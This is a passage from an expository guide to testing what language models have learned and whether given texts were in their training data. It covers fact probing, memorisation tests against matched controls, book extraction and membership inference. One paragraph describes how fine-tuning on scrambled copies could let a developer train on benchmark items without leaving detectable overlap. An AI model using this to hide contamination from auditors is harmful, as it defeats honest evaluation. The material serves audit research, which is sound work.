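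They regarded their scores as a lower bound, because another wording might get more correct answers. This was certainly true for citizenship. The template "X is __ citizen" calls for "Norwegian", but the answer key has "Norway", and the smaller BERT-base scored 0%. It scored 41.5% with "X is a citizen of __". *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) makes the same point with "Obama is a __ by profession", which is less clear than "Obama worked as a __". The scoring can also be too strict. BERT-large completed "Birds have" with "wings", but the key had "feathers". *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) criticises LAMA because a blank can have several correct answers.

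Researchers then began to search for better prompts automatically, using other facts of the same type as training examples. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that this wasn't a safe way to test what a model knows, even though learning that Dante was born in Florence shouldn't help with John Donne's birthplace. They replaced the words of each prompt with lists of numbers and tuned these on up to 1,000 facts that were not in the test, without changing BERT's parameters. BERT-base's accuracy rose from 31.1% with the handwritten templates to 48.6%.

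They then tuned prompts in the same way for a copy of BERT with random parameters, which cannot know any facts. It still got 19.9% right, compared with 50.8% for the trained model on the same questions. Tuning had fitted the prompts to the examples, mostly to the most common answer. "Antarctica" was the answer to 72% of the questions about continents, and with a tuned prompt the trained BERT placed Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica. Even a small change of wording can shift BERT towards a common answer. "Bishop" was the correct answer for 27.3% of people, but BERT gave it for 9.5% after "has the position of" and for 50.9% after "has the position of a".

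Names also made answers easier to guess. A simple classifier that used only the training examples and the words in each subject's name scored 24.6%. It learned, for example, that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. On a version of the test without such helpful names, BERT with handwritten templates scored 21.8%, below the 23.8% from always giving the most common answer.

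Zhong and colleagues therefore divided the test into 10,546 easy facts, which at least one control model could predict, and 23,493 hard ones. Compared with the handwritten templates, tuned prompts raised accuracy by 34 points on the easy facts and 9 points on the hard ones. The 9-point gain is the better estimate of what tuning uncovers in BERT, although the controls may have missed some patterns. BERT may also know some of the facts that are easy to guess, so subtracting 19.9% from 50.8% would not give the share of facts it knows.

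A later survey, *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), reports that it is still unclear how much of the improvement from tuned prompts comes from knowledge added by the tuning. The same doubt arises when an auditor fine-tunes a model on sample questions before testing it. With an open model, the auditor can repeat the procedure on a copy with random parameters to check whether the tuning alone produces correct answers.

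Newer studies of recall mostly ask ordinary multiple-choice or open-ended questions and try to control the facts instead of optimising the prompt, for instance by using invented facts or recent events. This doesn't remove every shortcut. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that accuracy on four-option questions rose almost as much for invented events left out of training as for those included, so they could not separate knowledge of particular events from familiarity with the documents' general style.

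### Texts that a model can recite but not use

Recall tests can also miss facts that a model has memorised as text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied this with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, giving a date of birth, a birthplace, a university, a subject, an employer and a place of work. The place of work followed from the employer, but they chose the other details at random so the model couldn't deduce them from one another.

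They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, which taught the models the question format. They then tested the models on questions about the other half. The models had seen these people's biographies but no questions about them.

A model trained on one biography per person predicted the first token of each detail in the biographies with more than 99% accuracy, but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. More than half of its correct answers were dates of birth, which always came straight after the name in the biographies and which it got right 33% of the time. Training on more varied texts improved the score, but larger models and more training didn't.

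| Biographies of each person in the training data | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five in different words, in a fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, with the sentences shuffled five times | 70% |
| Five in different words, with the sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict each detail from the model's activations at different points in a biography. In the model with one biography per person, the probe for the employer was right only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from all the preceding details and not from the person's name, and a question that contains only the name doesn't supply those details. In the model with five varied biographies, the probe identified the employer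 almost perfectly right after the person's name.

Two further results make it hard to predict from a corpus search which facts a model can answer questions about. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with one biography each. When only some people had varied biographies, accuracy also improved for those who had just one. A model may therefore be able to answer questions about a real fact that occurs once in its corpus, because it was trained on many varied texts about other people.

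These were small models trained on very uniform texts, so the percentages don't carry over to commercial systems. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses the same kind of biographies and justifies the choice by citing earlier work, which found that small models trained on them store and use facts much as large models do. The experiments by Kirchenbauer and colleagues point in the same direction, since plain lists of facts had a weak effect even though models of up to 8 billion parameters had memorised them almost completely.

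A model that can state a fact may still fail a slightly different question about it. In a companion study, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found models that gave a person's full date of birth but often failed when asked only for the year. Other models had learned everyone's month of birth and had been trained on 25,000 sample questions, but could not say whether the month was an even number for people outside that sample unless they wrote down the month first. An auditor should therefore ask for the fact in its usual form. If the model gets a derived question wrong, the auditor should let it write out intermediate steps before concluding that it doesn't know the fact.

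### Facts learned in one direction

The order in which a text states a fact also matters. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned models on invented statements such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that the random pairing was meant to avoid conflict or overlap with the original training data. Some facts always had the name first and others the description first, and each appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept this order.

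For facts learned with the description first, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for 96.7% of new questions that contained the description. When the question contained the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1% of the time. For facts with the name first, accuracy was 50.0% in the trained direction and 0% in reverse. In these reversed questions, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the same data, so the model wasn't just narrowly favouring another answer. Models could easily reverse a statement when it was in the prompt.

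Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern for real people. GPT-4 correctly answered 79% of questions asking for a celebrity's parent. When they took the resulting 1,573 parent-child pairs and asked for the child instead, it was right for only 33%, even though they counted a pair as correct if any of ten attempts succeeded. GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, for example, but could not name him as her son. This experiment is less conclusive because the contents of GPT-4's training data are unknown and its fine-tuning may have discouraged answers about private individuals. However, Llama-1 models without such fine-tuning showed the same difference.

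Later studies showed that the problem depends on how developers train the model. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. A modified form of fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed but names kept intact, which greatly improved their answers to reversed questions. They also argue that more data alone won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare even in trillions of tokens, and a rare fact may occur in only one order.

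The models in the original experiments are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how often current models fail. But the results still affect how an auditor should design a test. If the pamphlet and the blogs all say that Quillan designed the Marrowick lighthouse, "What did Edda Quillan design?" and "Who designed the Marrowick lighthouse?" are separate tests, and failing one does not show that the model would fail the other.

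### Failures of storage and failures of access

When a model can't answer, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it in a way that the question doesn't retrieve. The biographies are a clear case of the second, because the model could complete the texts. During training, it had associated the employer with the wrong cues, and fine-tuning it on questions afterwards didn't fix this. An access failure can therefore come from how the model stored the fact, and a better prompt may not be enough to fix it.

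Probe results from Gekhman and colleagues (2025) and, more tentatively, Ye and colleagues (2026) also suggest that models sometimes fail to access facts they have stored.

An auditor can look for an access failure without a probe by changing the prompt. If the model doesn't answer "Who designed the Marrowick lighthouse?", the auditor can ask the question in reverse, or supply the sentences that come before the fact in the pamphlet. If the model completes the text with "Edda Quillan", and doesn't do so after similar sentences about an invented lighthouse, it has stored something about the fact. If it still fails, the auditor can't conclude that the model hasn't stored the fact, because another prompt might work.

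### Facts that no training text states

A model can also answer correctly even if no training text states the fact. According to *Connecting the Dots* (2024), language models can infer a hidden structure from scattered training data and put it into words. Suppose developers remove every statement of Marrowick's location from the training data, but the remaining texts give its distance from several well-known towns, each in a different document. A model might still infer where Marrowick is, even though a search of the training data for a statement of its location would find nothing.

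This goes further than ordinary deduction from a prompt, because the pieces never appear together. It is also far from automatic, since the small models in the biography studies often failed to draw even a one-step inference from a stored fact without writing it down. How likely such an inference is probably depends on the model, the number of clues and whether the model is allowed to reason in writing before it answers.

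If an auditor wants to know whether a model can supply a piece of information, an inferred answer counts as much as a remembered one. This is especially important when developers have removed hazardous documents from the training data, because the model may reconstruct part of their content from harmless ones. But if the auditor wants to prove that the model saw the information in training, a correct answer is weak evidence, even after the auditor has ruled out guesses and hints. Exact wording is harder to infer than a fact, so testing whether the model has memorised the text can provide stronger evidence.

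## Testing for memorised text against matched controls

A memorisation test compares the probability a model assigns to a text with the probabilities it assigns to matched controls, which are similar texts from outside the training data. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into a formal test in which the auditor chooses the false positive rate in advance.

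### The procedure

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model has memorised the pamphlet about the Marrowick lighthouse. The test has five steps.

1. Choose a passage of 100 tokens, or about 75 words.
2. Split it into a prefix and a suffix of 50 tokens each.
3. Give the model the prefix and compute a score for how readily it produces the suffix.
4. Collect matched controls and score them in the same way. They should resemble the pamphlet in source, format, length and subject. Passages from local-history pamphlets that appeared after the training cutoff would be a good choice.
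5. Claim memorisation only if the passage scores higher than nearly all the controls.

The auditor must choose the prompts, the scoring method and the false positive rate before seeing any scores. An auditor who tries twenty prompts on the pamphlet and keeps the best score must do the same for every control.

### Greedy and probabilistic extraction

In greedy extraction, the model outputs its most probable token at every step. The score is 1 if the output matches the suffix exactly and 0 otherwise. Greedy extraction is the standard measure in research and in developers' reports on new models.

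In probabilistic extraction, the score is the probability that the model outputs the suffix when it samples each token from its predicted probabilities. The auditor can calculate this without drawing thousands of samples, by running the whole passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the suffix's 50 tokens.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose the model gives 49 of the 50 tokens in the suffix a probability of 0.99 each, but for the remaining token it gives the right one 0.40 and a wrong one 0.45. Greedy extraction fails because it picks the wrong token. The probability of the whole suffix is 0.99⁴⁹ × 0.40, or about 0.24, so the model would produce it in roughly one of every four attempts when sampled.

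Long suffixes have tiny probabilities even when the model predicts every token fairly well. A 50-token suffix has a probability of about 0.005 if the average per token is 0.9, and about 10⁻¹⁵ if the average is 0.5. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the scores of other suffixes of the same length.

In their main experiments, Cooper and colleagues restricted the model to its 40 most probable tokens at each step. If any token of the suffix is not among them, the score is exactly zero.

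### The conformal test

To decide how high a score must be, Cooper and colleagues use a conformal test, a statistical method that ranks a new score among known ones. With N controls, the p-value of a passage is:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the passage) / (N + 1)

If the model never saw the passage, and the auditor chose the controls in the same way as the passage, then all the scores come from the same distribution. The passage is therefore equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 999 controls there are 1,000 places, so the passage has a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten, whatever the distribution is.

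To find the threshold, the auditor multiplies the chosen false positive rate by N + 1 and rounds down. The result is the rank of the control that the passage must beat.

| Controls | False positive rate | Rate × (N + 1) | The passage must score above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 0.51 | No threshold exists |
| 99 | 1% | 1 | The highest control |
| 999 | 1% | 10 | The tenth-highest control |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 5.001 | The fifth-highest control |

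With 999 controls, a passage that scores above the tenth-highest control has at most nine controls at or above its score, so its p-value is at most (1 + 9) / 1,000, or 1%. A tie with the tenth-highest control gives 1.1%, which is too high to support a claim at the 1% level. With 50 controls, even a passage that scores above all of them has a p-value of 1/51, or about 2%, so no score could support such a claim.

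The false positive rate is an average over all the sets of controls an auditor might draw, so a particular set can put the threshold somewhat too high or too low. With 5,000 controls and a chosen rate of 0.1%, the true rate is between 0.03% and 0.2% for 95% of such sets. The rate also applies to one passage at a time, so an auditor who tests 1,000 unseen passages at the 1% level would make about ten false claims on average. With the simplest correction for multiple tests, 5,000 controls can keep the chance of any false claim below 5% for at most 250 passages.

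Poor controls can mislead in either direction. If they are harder to predict than the passage, for instance because they are full of names that became known after the cutoff, their scores are too low and the test gives too many false positives. If some of them were in the training data, perhaps because a new pamphlet quotes an old one, they can raise the threshold and hide memorisation. Sometimes no close match exists. For example, Arthur Conan Doyle wrote no Sherlock Holmes stories after the cutoff, so an auditor would have to compare his stories with recent mysteries by other authors and say so when reporting the result.

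The model may still have memorised a passage that doesn't reach the threshold.

### Results for Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, so they could check which texts it included. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles dated 2021 to 2023, which were in the training data, and 5,000 controls from articles dated 2024. Each passage had a 50-token prefix and a suffix of either 10 or 50 tokens.

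| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: members that the model completed | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| Greedy: false positive rate according to the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probabilistic: threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Probabilistic: members above the threshold, minus the 0.1% | 1.06% | 2.64% |

With 10-token suffixes, the model completed 377 members (7.54%) and 91 controls. The conformal formula adds one to both the number of completed controls and the total number of controls, which gives 92/5,001, or 1.84%. So about 24% of the apparent extractions (1.84 / 7.54) would be expected even if the model had never seen the text. A researcher who tested only members would have attributed all 7.54% to memorisation. The comparison can't show which of the 377 passages the model memorised, and the model may also have memorised some of those that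 were easy to predict.

With 50-token suffixes, the model completed far fewer members (37) but only one control. That control contained text from before the cutoff, so it was not a false positive.

Probabilistic extraction gives the clearest reason to prefer long suffixes. To keep the false positive rate at 0.1% with 10-token suffixes, the auditor must accept only those that the model is almost certain to produce, because many suffixes that were not in the training data also have high probabilities. With 50-token suffixes, a probability of one in 100,000 is enough. The longer suffixes therefore reveal more than twice as much memorisation, although the model completes them much less often.

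A thorough search found older text in 12 of the 5,000 controls. At the strictest level that 5,000 controls allow, where the single highest-scoring control sets the threshold, removing these 12 raised the share of 50-token suffixes counted as memorised from 0.44% to 3.06%. The share could also be too high, because articles from 2024 may describe newer people and events. That would make them harder to predict than the older articles and the threshold too low. Cooper and colleagues accept that some such difference can remain however carefully one chooses the controls.

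### Prompts that supply the text

Controls are even more important when the prompt is something other than the natural beginning of the passage. In an extreme case, Cooper and colleagues asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages word for word. It correctly repeated 70.1% of 3,000 members (passages in its training data), which would look like a very high extraction rate without controls. But it also repeated 70.6% of 3,000 non-members, because it was copying from the prompt. A threshold based on these controls would rule out any claim of memorisation.

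A more serious method can also count text as memorised when the model never saw it in training. In 2024, Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a text as memorised if a shorter prompt makes the model produce it. An algorithm searches for such prompts, which often look like gibberish. Cooper and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B with a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", and found a 14-token prompt for the 17-token line. They then tried a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training cutoff, and found a 22-token prompt for its 23 tokens. That prompt contained several words from the remark.

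The Brunson result shows that success by this method isn't sufficient evidence of memorisation. The model may still have memorised Gretzky's line, which is all over the internet. The result is only one example, and Cooper and colleagues had changed the rule for success. The original code often accepted prompts that then failed to produce the text, so they required an average probability of at least 0.9 per token instead of an exact output. Schwarzschild and colleagues had found no false positives when they tested their method on random strings and recent news sentences, but they used different models from those in their main results, and neither kind of text resembles a famous quotation.

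### Length, repetition and boilerplate

Short matches are weak evidence of memorisation because a model predicts many tokens correctly in any text. OLMo 2 32B predicted the first token of the suffix for 58% of the Wikipedia controls. If it predicted every token independently at this rate, it would complete ten tokens for about 0.4% of them (0.58¹⁰). It completed ten tokens for 1.8%, because easy tokens come in clusters, such as the rest of a long name or a standard phrase. These clusters rarely last 50 tokens, and at that length it completed only 0.02%.

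Studies in this field usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, but some accept much less. Cooper and colleagues criticise *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of copyrighted books, for counting every matching run of five or more words. Its prompts were detailed plot summaries, which could have supplied some of the matching words, and it had no controls to measure how often this happened.

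Even a long match is weak evidence of memorisation if the text is repetitive. A model that reads "I love you" several times will continue with the same words, whether or not its training data contained that repetition. In an informal check, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B also continued a repeated nonsense phrase, "green pizza telescope". Lists of consecutive numbers cause the same problem.

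Boilerplate, standard wording in which only a few details change, is harder to notice. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) give several examples in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. A genealogy website has a page for each surname, with the same questions about the family's origin and coat of arms. A model trained on the pages for many other surnames can complete the page for "Ragsdale" by copying the name from the prefix into those questions. Similarly, a web page with the transcript of a presentation begins with the title and then repeats it, so the prefix already contains most of the suffix.

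Matched controls correct for predictable boilerplate only if they contain as much of it as the text under test. Suitable controls for the Ragsdale page would be surname pages that the same website added after the model's training cutoff. The model would probably complete many of these too, which would raise the threshold for counting the Ragsdale page as memorised. Ordinary web pages would be poor controls because they would make the Ragsdale page look memorised even if it wasn't.

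### Completing text after its deletion

Liu and colleagues questioned whether completing a text proves that a model saw it in training. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text and checked the first 50 tokens of every training document. Given the first 25 tokens, their main model, with 1.6 billion parameters, could exactly reproduce the next 25 for 151,598 sequences. They deleted these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

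When the researchers removed only exact copies, the new model still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. They then used a much stricter filter, which removed any stretch of text that shared a run of five tokens with one of the sequences, and about 1% of the completions remained. This filter also deleted about 31% of the training data, so the new model had less text to learn from in general.

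Liu and colleagues checked a few randomly chosen deleted texts that a model could still complete, and found near-duplicates of all of them in the original training data. After the strictest filtering, most of the remaining completions were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case of a model composing an unpredictable text that matched a deleted one. Their conclusion concerns the usual definition of membership, which requires a text to share an n-gram with the training data. A model can complete a text that isn't a member in this sense, so completion doesn't prove membership, and deleting a text doesn't guarantee that the model will stop producing it.

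They also showed that someone could exploit this. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, such as part of a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and made up to 2,000 altered copies of each. Some copies had many of their tokens replaced with random ones, and others had letters switched between upper and lower case. After fine-tuning on these copies, several models could reproduce the original texts almost or entirely word for word. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could reproduce a text about tokenisation that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had posted online, when half the tokens in each copy were random. A dishonest developer could use this method to train a model on benchmark questions without leaving any long n-grams that a search could find.

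Cooper and colleagues reply that a text counts as a member of the training data if that data contains a sufficiently similar text, and the auditor decides how many differences to allow. The model completed the deleted sequences because it had trained on close copies, so these completions are evidence of memorisation. They add that the failures of one method cannot discredit a different method that uses properly matched controls.

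The two papers, which share an author, disagree more about what counts as a member of the training data than about what happened. The retraining experiment establishes that a model can effectively have trained on a text even if a search of its training data finds no exact copy, much as Bordt and Pawelczyk's model completed sequences that never occurred verbatim in its data. It doesn't establish that models often reproduce long, unusual texts without having seen anything like them. The reply explains the near-duplicates well, but it is an argument about definitions, and Cooper and colleagues did not repeat the retraining with all near-duplicates removed.

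Their definition also depends on how much difference the auditor allows. If a changed surname is allowed, the Ragsdale page counts as a member even if the model never saw a page about the Ragsdales. If the limit is five tokens in 50, the text that Karpathy posted counts as a non-member, because half the tokens in each copy were random. Yet the model clearly learned the text from those copies. Such scrambled copies are unlikely to occur by accident, and Liu and colleagues report that they failed to produce the effect with natural text.

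If the lighthouse passage scores above its threshold, the auditor can claim that the model was trained on this wording or something very close to it, though the exposure may have been incidental.

### Testing a whole book

Cooper and colleagues measured how much of a particular book a model had memorised by scoring every part of the book and comparing it with a newer book by the same author. They did this for four books that were in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B. The conformal test does not measure this, because it concerns passages drawn at random from a larger population.

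They slid a window of 100 tokens through each book in small steps and computed the probability of the last 50 tokens given the first 50. They scored the newer book in the same way. Its highest score, rounded up to the next power of ten, became the threshold for the older book. A character of the older book counts as memorised if any 50-token suffix that contains it scores above the threshold.

The researchers first had to remove old material from the newer books. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's poem "The Raven", which the model has almost certainly seen. Leaving such a passage in could have raised the threshold so far that almost nothing in the older book would pass. They used the AI model Claude to search for the sources of high-scoring passages, and a person checked each passage before removing it.

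| Book in the training data | Newer book by the same author | Threshold | Share memorised | Share at least 100,000 times above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none | Almost none |

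The threshold of 10⁻²⁷ for 50-token suffixes from *The Hunger Games* is equivalent to an average probability of about 0.29 per token, so it is less extreme than it looks. No passage from the same author's newer book scored higher. The threshold for 50-token suffixes from Wikipedia was about 10⁻⁵, partly because the controls were contaminated and probably also because encyclopedia articles contain more standard wording. An auditor therefore cannot reuse a threshold from a different kind of text.

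*Killer Instinct* was in the training data like the other three, but only one of its suffixes passed the threshold. A model can train on a whole book and memorise almost none of it, as far as this method can detect.

This method does not give a false positive rate. The windows overlap and come from a single newer book, so they are not independent samples from a population, and the threshold is just the highest score among them. The threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* is a million times higher than the one for *The Hunger Games*, which suggests that a different comparison book could change the results considerably. As a stricter check, Cooper and colleagues also applied the highest threshold, 10⁻²¹, to all the books. The column for passages at least 100,000 times above the threshold roughly shows how much each result depends on borderline cases.

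Removing quotations from the newer book lowers the threshold and so increases the share that counts as memorised, which makes it important to document each removal. The researchers left quotations in the older books because they wanted to measure the whole text, so some of the memorised passages may be other writers' words. Popular books are also quoted widely online, and the test can't show whether the model learned a passage from the book or from a quotation.

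### Memorised text that is impractical to extract

A text can pass these tests and still be practically impossible to obtain from the model by sampling. If a suffix has probability p, the chance of generating it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 95% chance requires about 3/p attempts. At the *Da Vinci Code* threshold of 10⁻²¹, that is 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

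Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a text "extractably memorised" only if it passes the comparison with controls and a realistic number of attempts would produce it. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* meets this definition, compared with the 68.5% that counts as memorised. Allowing up to five token edits in each suffix raises the extractable share to 18.7%.

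An alternative to random sampling is an algorithm that keeps several promising continuations at each step and extends them in parallel. With about as much computation as 20 ordinary attempts per passage, it recovered 10.4% of the book word for word, including some text that 100,000 random attempts would probably not have produced. What counts as realistic therefore depends on the best available method and may change as methods improve.

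This difference could matter in court. Lemley and Cooper (2026) report in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that a German court found in 2025 that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, while an English court decided that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of the pictures at issue. American courts have not yet decided the question. Lemley and Cooper expect them to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. On that view, a court would care more about the 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* than about the 68.5%. Lemley has represented defendants in some of the AI copyright cases the article discusses.

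## Inferring training exposure when the corpus is closed

Most training texts leave too weak a trace to pass a test for memorisation. *Killer Instinct* was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, for example, but almost none of it passed. An auditor who can't search the training data can use membership inference, which tries to determine whether a text was included from the model's outputs, usually the probabilities it assigns to the text. This works poorly for single texts and better for whole datasets, where weak signals from many texts can be combined.

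### Scores for a single text

Training makes the training texts more probable, so the simplest method is to check how well the model predicts the text. The usual score is the loss, which is the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token. A low loss is a sign of membership. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, compare this method with four refinements:

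- Min-K% Prob averages over only the least likely tokens, because models predict common words well in any text.
- A reference-model score subtracts the loss of another model, ideally one that never saw the text.
- The zlib score divides the loss by the size of the text after compression, since repetitive text compresses well.
- The neighbourhood score compares the loss with the losses of slightly altered copies.

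In an invented example, a model was trained on a ten-token sentence from the Marrowick pamphlet but not on a ten-token legal notice. The model gives eight tokens in the pamphlet sentence a probability of 0.5 each and two unusual names 0.2 each. It gives eight stock words in the notice 0.99 each and two names 0.02 each. A reference model has a loss of 1.40 on the pamphlet sentence and 0.80 on the notice.

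| | Loss | Loss on the two least likely tokens | Loss minus the reference model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pamphlet sentence (member) | 0.88 | 1.61 | −0.52 |
| Legal notice (non-member) | 0.79 | 3.91 | −0.01 |

Lower scores suggest membership, so plain loss points to the wrong text and the other two scores point to the right one. A reference model should be trained on similar data without the text in question, but good ones are hard to find because most developers collect the same web pages. Duan and colleagues tried several reference models and found that most worked poorly.

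### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures and held back another 25,000. The loss method judged membership correctly for 60% of the pictures, but it could reliably identify only some of the non-members. The 1% of pictures with the highest losses were all non-members. Of the 1% with the lowest losses, where the method was most confident of membership, only 48% were members.

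Two methods can have the same average accuracy even if one identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses on the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time on every example. Only the first can support an accusation that a particular text was in the training data. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. At that rate, the loss method found no members.

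A low false positive rate matters even more when members are rare. If 100 of 10,000 texts are members, a test with 60% power and a 40% false positive rate flags 60 members and 3,960 non-members, so fewer than 2% of the texts it flags are members. A test with only 5% power and a 0.1% false positive rate flags 5 members and about 10 non-members, so about a third of the texts it flags are members.

Carlini and colleagues also developed a stronger method, LiRA (Likelihood Ratio Attack). They train many models, some with a given example and some without it, and check which group's losses on that example are closer to the loss of the model being tested. At low false positive rates, LiRA identified ten times as many training examples as earlier methods.

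### Early successes that disappeared

Researchers often tested membership inference on WikiMIA, a dataset that takes its members from Wikipedia articles about events before 2017 and its non-members from articles about events after the start of 2023. Min-K% Prob reached an AUC of about 0.7 on it.

Duan and colleagues made a fairer comparison using Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Its developers had trained it on a public collection, the Pile, and held back part of it, so members and non-members came from the same sources and period. None of the five methods reached an AUC of 0.6, except on computer code from GitHub. On Wikipedia articles with the largest model, plain loss had an AUC of 0.516 and the reference-model score had an AUC of 0.579.

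*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* gives two main reasons why methods for detecting whether a text was in the training data perform poorly. First, developers train language models on huge corpora and use most texts only about once, which leaves little trace of any one text. The methods worked better on models trained repeatedly on the same data. Second, texts outside the training data (non-members) share much of their wording with texts in it (members). In the average held-out Wikipedia text, 32.5% of the seven-word runs also occurred in the training data. Changing a few tokens of a member was also often enough to make the methods classify it as a non-member, so an auditor who relies on them could miss lightly edited copies.

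In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) showed that Min-K% Prob had been distinguishing old articles from new ones on WikiMIA. They replaced WikiMIA's members with older Wikipedia articles from the held-out part of the Pile, so that neither group was in Pythia's training data, and the method's AUC was still about 0.7.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built "blind" classifiers, which judge texts without querying the model. On WikiMIA, a classifier based on which words occur found 94.7% of members (texts in the training data) at a false positive rate of 5%, while the best published attack found 43.2%. Checking whether a text mentioned any date from 2023 or later found 52.3%. For scientific papers, they guessed that a paper was a member if it cited nothing from 2022 onwards. This found 10.6% of members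 with no false positives, compared with 5.9% at a 1% false positive rate for the best attack.

Blind classifiers, which never query the model, did better than membership inference attacks on all eight datasets that Das and colleagues examined, although sometimes only slightly. The comparison is not entirely even, because most of the classifiers learned from labelled members and non-members, which many attacks don't have. The results also don't prove that the attacks detect nothing. But if a blind classifier can separate the two groups, an attack's success on them is no evidence of training exposure. An auditor should therefore try a blind classifier on the suspect texts and the matched controls before running an attack on either.

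### Why the false positive rate is unknown

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in a position paper, *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, that no membership inference attack, however good, can prove that a closed model was trained on a given text. Such proof requires knowing how often the test would give a positive result for a model trained without the text. Measuring this directly means retraining the model many times with the text left out. Outsiders have neither the training data nor the exact procedure, and retraining would be too expensive anyway.

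Scoring control texts that the model never saw cannot replace retraining the model without the pamphlet. Suppose that half of all training runs without the pamphlet would produce a model with an unusually low loss on it, but no run would do so for the controls. The controls would then suggest a false positive rate of zero, although the true rate for the pamphlet is 50%. Ranking the text among its controls, as the conformal test does, gives a valid false positive rate only if the text is in effect a random draw from the same set as the controls. Controls written after the training cutoff usually fail this condition.

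Some researchers compare texts from just before and just after the model's stated cutoff, so that the two sets are closer in date. This doesn't test whether older texts were in the training data. The effective cutoff can also differ between sources, so the texts from just before the stated cutoff may all be absent from the training data. The test would then detect no exposure, even if older texts from the same source were included.

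Maini and colleagues suggest using unpublished drafts as controls. Zhang and colleagues object that a final version usually differs in quality from its drafts, and that publishing a text changes what other people write. They imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on reviews and Wikipedia articles about the novels, but not on the novels themselves, would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version.

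How much this last objection matters depends on the claim. A novelist who accuses a developer of copying her book must show that the model didn't learn the wording elsewhere, but an auditor who only wants to know whether a benchmark leaked can count incidental exposure as a leak. Mismatched controls are a problem for both.

Zhang and colleagues allow three exceptions, two of which require preparation before publication. One is a random canary, whose owner can calculate the false positive rate because the canary was drawn at random. The other is a watermark, for which the publisher uses a secret key to favour some words slightly over others and later tests whether the model's output shows the same preference.

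The third method is to extract a long, unpredictable text from the model. Zhang and colleagues estimate its false positive rate as the number of prompts tried divided by the number of equally plausible continuations. With 1,000 prompts and a billion continuations, that is one in a million. This is only a rough guide, because nobody can count the plausible continuations and they are not equally likely. The model may also have learned the text from a near-duplicate, as Liu and colleagues' deletion experiments showed.

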